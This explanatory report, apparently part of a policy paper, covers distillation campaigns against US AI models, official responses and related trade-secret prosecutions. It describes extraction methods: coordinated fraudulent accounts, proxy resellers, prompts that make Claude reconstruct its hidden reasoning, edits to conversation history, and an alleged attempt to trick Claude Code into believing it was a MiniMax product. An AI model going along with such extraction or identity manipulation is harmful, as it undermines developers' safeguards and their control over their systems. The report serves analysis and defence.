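A copier asks a stronger model questions that target a skill it wants, such as fixing software bugs, then discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. In a small published example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A developer pays for such answers once and can reuse them for every later model.

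The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. The grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. When Alibaba distilled its own models, according to its technical report on Qwen3, a student that only copied answers scored 55.0 per cent on a mathematics contest, while one that also got the teacher's feedback on its own attempts scored 74.4 per cent. Alibaba's students could learn from the probability the teacher gave each possible next word. Claude's customers don't see those probabilities, so a copier working from outside would probably gain less.

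Copiers also want the teacher model's reasoning. Advanced models work through a problem step by step before they answer, and developers usually hide some or all of this "chain of thought". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This reconstruction may differ from the model's original reasoning, but it can still teach a student model to work in steps.

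A single distillation request can look like ordinary use. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. It becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Copiers therefore spread their requests out. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so copiers there buy access from proxy services that resell it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

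### What a copier gets

A thief with stolen weights has the whole model, including abilities nobody has tested, and can run it immediately. Distillation transfers only the abilities that the copier's questions bring out, and only as much of them as the student model can learn. The copier first needs a capable model of its own, which takes chips, data and skilled engineers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, expects defences against distillation to affect post-training, which refines a model's abilities, and limits on computing power to affect pretraining, the long and expensive stage that builds its basic abilities.

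Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the original from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. That is plausible, since a distilled model learns only from the examples its developer chooses. But any capable model with weak safeguards poses this danger, whatever its origin. A thief could train the safeguards out of stolen weights, and a Chinese laboratory that built a model without copying would still decide what it refuses to do.

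### The February disclosures

OpenAI first complained about distillation in early 2025, when it and Microsoft said they had been banning accounts they suspected of it, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on China. Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026) quotes its complaint about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, and Mahmood quotes its description of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for extracting capabilities. The same week, Google reported that "commercially motivated" actors were trying to clone its Gemini model but did not name them, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

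Anthropic published much more detail on 23 February. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had high confidence in these attributions, which relied on network addresses, technical details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

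The campaign looks much smaller from the point of view of a single account:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts = about 670 exchanges per account

A programmer who uses Claude all day could reach 670 exchanges within a few weeks. Anthropic gave no dates for these campaigns, but it did for a later one. In a letter to two senators on 10 June, it accused people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*:

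28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 accounts ÷ 45 days = about 26 exchanges per account per day

If the accounts were equally busy, a limit on each account could halve the campaign only by restricting every customer to 13 exchanges a day. The copier could then double the number of accounts. Some copiers use each account more heavily, though. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which means an average of at least 3,400 exchanges each, and a limit could catch some of those accounts.

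The cost of the February campaigns depends on the length and price of the answers. Suppose that each exchange produced 2,000 tokens and that a million tokens cost $25, in line with Anthropic's list price for its Opus models at the time:

16,000,000 exchanges × 2,000 tokens = 32 billion tokens

32,000 million tokens × $25 per million = $800,000

This total leaves out the cost of sending the questions. Programming answers of 10,000 tokens each would raise it to $4 million, while discounted access through resellers would lower it. Even $4 million is only 1 per cent of the $400 million that Mahmood cites for the largest training runs of 2024. But 32 billion tokens is little text for training a model from scratch. DeepSeek reported pretraining its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. The copied answers could not have replaced pretraining, though a well-chosen set of that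 size could make a large difference in post-training.

The campaigns continued after Anthropic exposed them. By September the company was reporting nearly 200 million exchanges, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On the same assumptions, those exchanges would have cost about $10 million.

### The memorandum and the cable

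The White House took up the complaint on 23 April 2026, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued memorandum NSTM-4, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. According to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai, it promised closer information sharing with companies, joint work on defences and a search for ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. ASIS International reports that Kratsios wrote that copiers could offer models that seem to match American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the timing was awkward, because President Trump was due to visit Beijing the next month to seek economic concessions.

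The memorandum blamed entities "principally based in China". A State Department cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and warned other countries about them, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. The administration did not want to discourage American developers from using distillation, so he also wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open AI development, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

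### The September advisory

The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (AA26-251A), published on 8 September 2026 by the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024 and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

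| Company | Period | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to train R1 and V3 in reasoning, legal work, writing and agent tasks |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and "significant" Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models' programming, customer service and image creation |
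| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Used Claude and Gemini to improve M2's reasoning and programming, and tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve Step 4's programming and agent functions |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop reasoning |

Some of the dates for DeepSeek do not fit. R1 came out in January 2025, before Anthropic had released any of the four Claude models that DeepSeek supposedly used. GPT-5 and two of those Claude models came out in August and September 2025, after the alleged campaign had ended. The agencies may mean later versions that DeepSeek released under the same names, but they did not specify any. The accusation could still be true, but the list of models can't explain the original R1, which caused most of the alarm.

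The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. On the assumptions above, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have cost about $7,500. Adding 10% to the published figure would have taken about 75 times as many exchanges. DeepSeek may have collected far more from other providers, or from Anthropic without being noticed, but the agencies gave no total. They may have meant what American developers spent building the teacher models, which is a reasonable complaint, but DeepSeek did not bear that expense.

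In their advisory, the U.S. agencies wrote only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state directed the companies. The Straits Times reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that government policies encourage distillation in general but do not instruct companies to copy American models. Awareness alone doesn't usually make a state legally responsible, so the advisory is a stronger basis for measures against the companies than for retaliation against China.

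The agencies recommended that developers detect suspicious accounts, quietly make their models' answers less useful to suspected copiers, and share information with other model providers, cloud companies and resellers. Warning signs include use around the clock and new subscriptions that are immediately used to their maximum, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

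### Degrading the answers

A developer can shorten the reasoning it shows a suspected copier, vary the style of its answers or switch the account to a weaker model without saying so. Secrecy matters because a copier who notices will move to another account, and the agencies believe that the Chinese companies already test answers for such changes. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that innocent customers may get worse answers without knowing it. If a developer had 10 million honest accounts and wrongly suspected one in 1,000, 10,000 customers would be affected. The agencies want developers to tell legitimate safety researchers about any changes, but to do that developers must first identify which users are legitimate researchers.

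Other defences protect a model's reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a "preserved thinking" feature that Anthropic introduced to stop customers from editing a conversation's history, a method copiers had used to extract reasoning.

Just Security judged private defences insufficient and argued for government penalties. More recent evidence is somewhat more encouraging. According to The Business Times, a person familiar with Z.AI's plans told Reuters in November 2026 that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The claim comes from one anonymous source, and Z.AI did not immediately comment, but it is the best public sign so far that deterrence by denial can work against distillation.

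### Sharing intelligence and easing antitrust limits

No single company sees a whole campaign if the copier uses several models and cloud services. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation by April 2026. Governments can add information from their intelligence agencies and give the companies somewhere to pool what they know. SecureWorld notes that the advisory called for wider sharing but did not specify who would organise it or what legal protection participants would have.

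That protection matters because American antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Sharing a list of fraudulent accounts would probably fit that description. An agreement on which customers to refuse or how many answers to sell them would be much riskier, since companies could use it to shut out a smaller rival or keep prices high.

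The 2015 law that protects companies when they share signs of a cyberattack includes an antitrust exemption. That exemption may not cover sharing information about distillation, because the law's definition of a threat excludes conduct that "solely involves" violating consumer terms of service. Congress could settle the question by adding a narrow exemption for sharing technical evidence of fraudulent accounts. Pricing and ordinary refusals to sell would remain subject to the usual antitrust rules.

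American banking law offers a useful precedent. Banks must check who their customers are, and the Patriot Act protects them when they share suspicions of money laundering with one another. Much of this would transfer to AI companies, which also see only part of what a customer does. But a bank usually deals with other regulated banks, while many AI resellers operate abroad and have an interest in hiding their customers.

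### Checking customers and the trade in logs

Identity checks make fraudulent accounts more expensive. Anthropic has tightened its checks on the educational, security-research and start-up accounts that copiers most often exploited. A government could require similar checks from every large provider, so that copiers couldn't move to the least careful one. It could also extend the requirement to resellers, although those outside its jurisdiction could ignore it.

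Proxy services can pay real people to open accounts or buy subscriptions in the name of a genuine company. According to ASIS International, a House report in April found that Chinese users had kept access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad even after American laboratories tightened their controls. Strict checks also burden honest customers, some of whom have good reasons not to give an AI company their passport.

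Checks also don't stop copiers from using answers that have already left the provider. A reseller passes each question and answer through its own servers, so it can keep copies and sell the conversation logs. A laboratory that buys them needs no account and sends no suspicious requests, and the people who asked the questions may be ordinary customers unaware of the sale. The newsletter weijinresearch makes a similar point about logs that users post publicly on sites such as GitHub, which a copier can collect without contacting the provider. Developers could cut off resellers they catch selling logs, but they would have to learn about the sale from someone else. Logs are less useful to a copier than answers to its own questions, because it can't choose the subjects, though a large enough collection would cover most common tasks.

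### Contract, trade-secret and computer-misuse law

Breach of contract is the simplest legal claim. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. But someone who copies a model through a proxy may never have agreed to those terms, and an American company that wins damages against a firm in Beijing may struggle to collect them. Copyright offers little help, because American law requires a human author and OpenAI's terms give customers ownership of the answers.

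The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act covers valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids getting such information by deception but allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions. A model's answers are hard to call secret when they are sold to millions of customers. The developer has a stronger claim over reasoning hidden from users, especially if the copier used false accounts to extract it.

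*Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) may help developers argue that a large collection of answers is secret even if each answer is not. Anyone could look up an insurance quote on Compulife's website, but a federal appeals court held that using a bot to take millions of quotes could still be misappropriation. A court might rule differently on distillation, though, because Compulife's competitor copied part of an existing database, while a model writes each answer when a customer asks for it.

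The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bans entering a computer without authorisation or exceeding permitted access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that someone entitled to see information doesn't break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who trains a competing model on Claude's answers has therefore probably not broken it either. A copier that returns under false names after Anthropic has banned it has a weaker defence. In 2016, a federal appeals court found a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its network addresses. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that, according to the White House memorandum, the hacking and trade-secret laws are inadequate for copying on this scale.

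### Sanctions and the bills before Congress

Existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov 2026), so the US government would have to act against the companies that do it. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert copying that amounts to theft. Just Security proposes escalating in phases, using the Entity List, a new sanctions order under emergency economic powers and two lists of companies linked to China's military. The Jamestown Foundation found Chinese researchers with military ties working on distillation, but this is weak grounds for adding a company to a military list unless the researchers worked for it.

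By mid-October the administration had put no company on the Entity List for distillation, according to Zhou, and it has postponed listing DeepSeek. A listing would make it harder for a laboratory to get American chips and software, but would do little directly to stop the copying, because Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China and copiers use false names.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) would push the US government to identify copiers in China and Russia and to consider sanctions. It also encourages a government-supported centre where companies can share information. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the bill in April, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, co-sponsored it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without objection, according to 何, but it had not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for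 Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

何 describes critics who object that the bill relies too heavily on companies' terms of service, which differ from firm to firm and can change at any time. A company could in effect widen a federal offence by rewriting its terms. The critics would instead require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They would also have the government publish a summary of the evidence against each company it names, though some of that evidence might come from secret sources, and they want protection for open-source developers and safety researchers. These changes would make the bill fairer and easier to defend in court.

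In October, Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides introduced a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would give NIST 180 days to define distillation attacks with industry's help and develop voluntary standards for stopping them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). The bill went to the House science committee. Voluntary standards won't deter a Chinese laboratory, but an agreed definition would help with almost every other measure, because companies can't share evidence or refuse customers consistently without one.

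### Theft or a breach of terms

CNAS (2026), an American think tank, lists several uncontroversial uses of distillation. OpenAI, for example, sells tools that let customers train custom versions of its models, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI used the technique for its Olmo 3 model. CNAS calls distillation "adversarial" when it is unauthorised, large in scale and benefits a foreign adversary. The last criterion makes sense for a security policy but is an odd test for theft, because the same act would be wrong or acceptable depending on which country benefited.

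The best argument for calling distillation theft is that the copiers allegedly lied about who and where they were, evaded bans and extracted reasoning that the developer had chosen not to sell. The arguments against are that the developer still has its model, somebody usually paid for the answers, and companies study competitors' products all the time. Fraud seems a better description than theft when a laboratory uses false accounts to get ordinary answers, while taking hidden reasoning is closer to stealing a secret. A laboratory that bought access openly and then broke the developer's ban on training competing models would have a contract dispute with the developer.

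American developers can be accused of inconsistency when they object to distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and news organisations are suing several of them for training on copyrighted work without permission. Fortune (2026) connected Anthropic's complaint about distillation to the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Engadget reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court to using output from OpenAI's models to train xAI's.

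Anthropic can reply that its settlement concerned pirated books, and that the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought ones was fair use. That reply also helps its Chinese competitors, because it implies that learning from someone else's work is acceptable if the trainer obtained the work lawfully. The inconsistency doesn't excuse fraud, but it makes other countries less likely to accept that training on a competitor's answers is wrong in itself.

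### How much Chinese progress it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, also citing better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lin reports that Moonshot has denied that distillation produced K3's gains and credits changes to the model's architecture. All of them have reasons to favour their own explanation. So does Anthropic, which supports chip controls and argues that if distillation were not taken into account, the progress of Chinese laboratories would look like proof that those controls don't work.

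Fable 5's answers could have shaped little more than the last stage of K3's training, because Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and K3 was alarming Washington by July. That stage can still matter a great deal for programming and agent tasks. The delay to GLM-5.5 also suggests that Z.AI relied on distillation to some extent. Yet Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November and claimed that a new design let it match models about three to four times its size. If independent tests confirm that, Chinese laboratories would continue to make progress without distillation, but more slowly.

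A better test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with answers from American models and one without, and compare the results. Chinese laboratories could do this but have no reason to publish the outcome. American researchers could run a smaller version with their own models, which would help officials decide how much disruption to honest customers the defences justify.

### China's reply

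The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, The Next Web reports.

Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft. They made no firm commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. Chinese developers have since asked the country's industry ministry what separates ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their answers, according to one person familiar with the discussions.

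Sanctions could make such a boundary harder to agree, and China can retaliate. A 2021 law lets it impose countermeasures on people and organisations that help carry out foreign sanctions against it, and in 2025 it restricted exports of rare-earth metals during a tariff dispute with the United States. Before sanctioning a Chinese laboratory over fake accounts, the American government therefore has to consider what a shortage of those metals would cost American manufacturers.

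## Prosecuting and sanctioning those responsible

Once investigators know who took something, the government can try to prosecute that person. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt what the defendant did and, for the most serious charges, whom the defendant meant to help. In the main AI case so far, American prosecutors proved the theft but did not convince the judge that the defendant meant to help a foreign government.

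### What a prosecutor must prove

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences, one of which is theft of trade secrets. To prove it, a prosecutor must show that the owner took reasonable steps to protect the information and that it was valuable because others didn't know it. The prosecutor must also show that the defendant knowingly took or copied it without permission, meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that this would harm the owner.

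To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a "foreign instrumentality", an organisation that such a government largely owns or controls. They don't have to prove harm to the owner. Access records can prove that an engineer copied a file, but they seldom show whom he hoped to help. He may only want to make money in a country whose government would also gain from his success.

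Prosecutors have a better chance when the thief dealt with a state body from the start. The Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Convicted Of Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, and Conspiracy* reports that a judge found Hao Zhang guilty of stealing from two American companies between 2010 and 2015. Zhang and his colleagues had planned their business with Tianjin University, a state institution, so the evidence showed whom the thefts would benefit.

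| Offence | Foreign link the prosecutor must prove | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| US: theft of trade secrets | None | 10 years |
| US: economic espionage | Intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | 15 years |
| US: acting as an undeclared foreign agent | Agreement to act under a foreign government's direction or control | 10 years |
| UK: obtaining or disclosing trade secrets | Acting for a foreign power when the defendant knew or should have known it, or intending to benefit one | 14 years |
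| China: stealing trade secrets for a foreign party | A recipient abroad, whether a state or a private company | 15 years |

The British offence is in section 2 of the National Security Act 2023. Its "should have known" wording could matter if people recruited by fake consultancies claim they thought the client was a real think tank. A British jury can convict if the warning signs were obvious, while an American jury in an economic espionage case has to find actual knowledge or intent. The Act also replaced a 1911 law that referred to an "enemy". That word was central to the case against two alleged Chinese spies, which collapsed in 2025.

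The trade-secret offence in China's Criminal Law doesn't require any link to a foreign state. The Counter-Espionage Law, which the legislature widened in 2023, covers documents and data "related to national security and interests" but doesn't define that phrase. An unpublished training method could easily qualify, and so could material that a foreign company collects for ordinary market research. Chinese prosecutors have an easier task than American ones, mostly because the law leaves a defendant less to dispute. The Criminal Law allows life imprisonment for espionage and, in the gravest cases, death.

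### Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. He copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems for using other companies' chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. This material covered how to build and run a training cluster, and the charges did not concern model weights. The 2024 indictment alleged that he hid the copying from Google's monitoring by pasting text into a notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading those.

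During the same period, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said he got an intern to use his Google badge while he was in China, to make it look as if he was in the office.

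According to the indictment, Google noticed in early December 2023 that he was uploading files from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had kept no confidential material. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It searched his past network activity only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads. If Google had deleted its network records after 12 months, it would have lost the evidence for about the first seven months of copying. The FBI searched his home in January 2024 and arrested him in March.

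On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage after an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports. The evidence of economic espionage included his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. Prosecutors also showed that he planned to work with two state-controlled organisations.

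Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August. He had earlier interpreted the law broadly, holding, according to Courthouse News, that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft and that the thief need not have handed anything over. The prosecution failed because Ding copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with state bodies came from the following autumn. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* quotes Chhabria telling prosecutors that "you never linked" the two.

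Prosecutors tried to make up for the missing evidence by pointing to Ding's transfer of the files to his own computer in December 2023, when his plans were clearer. At a hearing, Chhabria doubted that this was a new theft, since Ding was only moving what he had already stolen. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that there was "no indication at trial" that any of Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the Chinese government. That finding also undercuts Mahmood's claim that Ding collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers. Miller's *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (2026) reports that the judge called the case a "rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors won a conviction without enough evidence on one element.

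The ruling shows that the charge may be hard to prove in future cases, because an insider may well steal first and look for a backer later. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, add that even a defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof of whom he meant to help. Prosecutors therefore need evidence of the thief's plans that dates from the months when he was copying the material, such as messages or drafts of a business proposal.

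The theft convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* also reports a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The sentence's length may help Ding, a permanent resident, avoid deportation, which can be almost automatic after a theft sentence of a full year.

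The judge in Ding's case thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort". Federal guidelines for this crime depend heavily on the victim's financial loss, and a range that low implies the court counted little or no loss. Google still had its documents, and Ding's company had apparently not taken any of its business. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker, pleaded guilty to the same offence in 2025. Prosecutors put his employer's loss at $35 million, and he received more than seven years. Someone who steals model weights could get a light sentence if the court considers only the developer's lost sales. Congress could direct the commission that writes the guidelines to take more account of the cost of developing what was stolen.

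The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage convictions. The ban on trying someone twice does not prevent this, because an appeals court could restore the jury's verdict without a new trial. Ding has also appealed his own conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan

The case of the recorder in OpenAI's conference room is at a much earlier stage. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined the company in July 2025, is charged only with intercepting or trying to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government.

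The charge is much easier to prove than economic espionage. It requires a deliberate attempt to record a private conversation, and prosecutors do not have to show that anyone said anything valuable or that a state was waiting for the recording. The charge also let the FBI act quickly, and agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket.

CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that, according to a prosecution filing that month, Alfozan often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI project in the kingdom. He allegedly agreed but wanted to wait until he owned his OpenAI shares. Prosecutors also said that company executives had met government officials in the room around the time he planted the device. The messages are consistent with spying, but also with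 an attempt by a country investing heavily in AI to hire a well-paid engineer.

On 19 October, Judge Alex Tse refused bail to the Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's headquarters. The prosecution later conceded that it was "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. Tse then ordered his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that Tse said the court had "no spy story" before it at that stage. Further charges are possible, because a prosecutor said at the same hearing that investigators had found 540 recordings on one device, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on the engineer's computer.

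On 25 November the government asked a court to return him to custody, citing his ties to Saudi Arabia and his communications with its officials. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave 3 December as the expected hearing date. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, although his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

In an earlier Silicon Valley case, prosecutors could use payments to prove a foreign connection without having to put a value on the information passed. Ahmad Abouammo, who worked for Twitter, gave confidential information about Saudi dissidents to a close associate of the Saudi crown prince. In return he received an expensive watch and hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to an appeals court opinion filed with the US Supreme Court (2025). A jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

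### Coordinating the cases

The Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023 to stop adversaries from illegally acquiring advanced technology. It included the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and 14 federal prosecutors' offices in 12 metropolitan regions, according to MeriTalk's *Justice, Commerce Security Leaders to Head New Tech Strike Force*. By the end of 2024 the strike force had brought 25 cases, including Ding's. Many of the others concerned smuggled goods. The government has since reportedly disbanded the strike force.

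Attorney General Todd Blanche created the Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October 2026, and the Justice Department announced it on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its six functions, which include organising the department's AI cases, preventing conflicts between investigations, recommending priorities and writing guidance for prosecutors. When the task force asks, prosecutors are supposed to notify it before they open an AI-related investigation or bring charges. They need not do so if public safety or evidence is at immediate risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

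The new task force has a broader remit than the strike force, covering fraud and other misuse of AI as well as theft by foreign states. Its members all come from the Justice Department, whereas the strike force had a leader from the Commerce Department, whose agents investigate breaches of export controls. The task force may be able to get those agents' help through the Super Intelligence Force, the wider government group led by Jay Clayton, but that adds a step.

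A coordinating body could also restrain what officials say in public. Remarks like Clayton's about the Alfozan case can prejudice a jury, and they can embarrass the government if nothing more emerges.

### When the suspect is abroad

CNN's *Two former Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2019) reports that two other men charged in the Twitter case were believed to be in Saudi Arabia when prosecutors announced the charges. An arrest warrant achieves little while a suspect stays in a country that won't extradite him, but suspects sometimes travel. American agents arrested Hao Zhang when he landed in Los Angeles in 2015. In 2018, Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer pursuing jet-engine secrets, and later extradited him to the United States. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, but he went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

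A government can impose sanctions without arresting anyone. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, requires the US president to penalise foreign people and organisations that knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security or the economy. Organisations face at least five penalties, which the president chooses from a list. Individuals lose access to American assets and visas. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* describes the law as particularly useful when American courts can't practically reach the culprits.

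The government first used it on 24 February 2026, over the hacking tools that Williams had sold. King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) names the targets as Sergey Zelenyuk, his Russian company Operation Zero, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. The Treasury also froze any assets they had under US jurisdiction.

On 19 October the State Department used the law to sanction Zhisuan and four other Chinese organisations. These were MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, and three organisations connected to MiraclePlus. The sanctions forbid Americans to buy significant amounts of the five organisations' shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The Treasury put the five on a list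 for partial restrictions, not the one that freezes assets.

These sanctions came two months after Ding's acquittal on the espionage charges but do not contradict it, because the sanctions law doesn't require that a foreign government benefit. The State Department says that the theft "occurred on or after January 5, 2023", the day the law took effect. Ding had been copying files for more than seven months by then, so the case for sanctions has to rest on the last few months of uploads or on the later transfer that Chhabria doubted was a theft. MiraclePlus may also say that it invested in a start-up without knowing where its ideas came from, but no jury has to decide either that or the timing of the theft.

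Sanctions of this kind probably hurt an investment firm more than a start-up, because the firm may want American partners for its other companies. China's commerce ministry called the US sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

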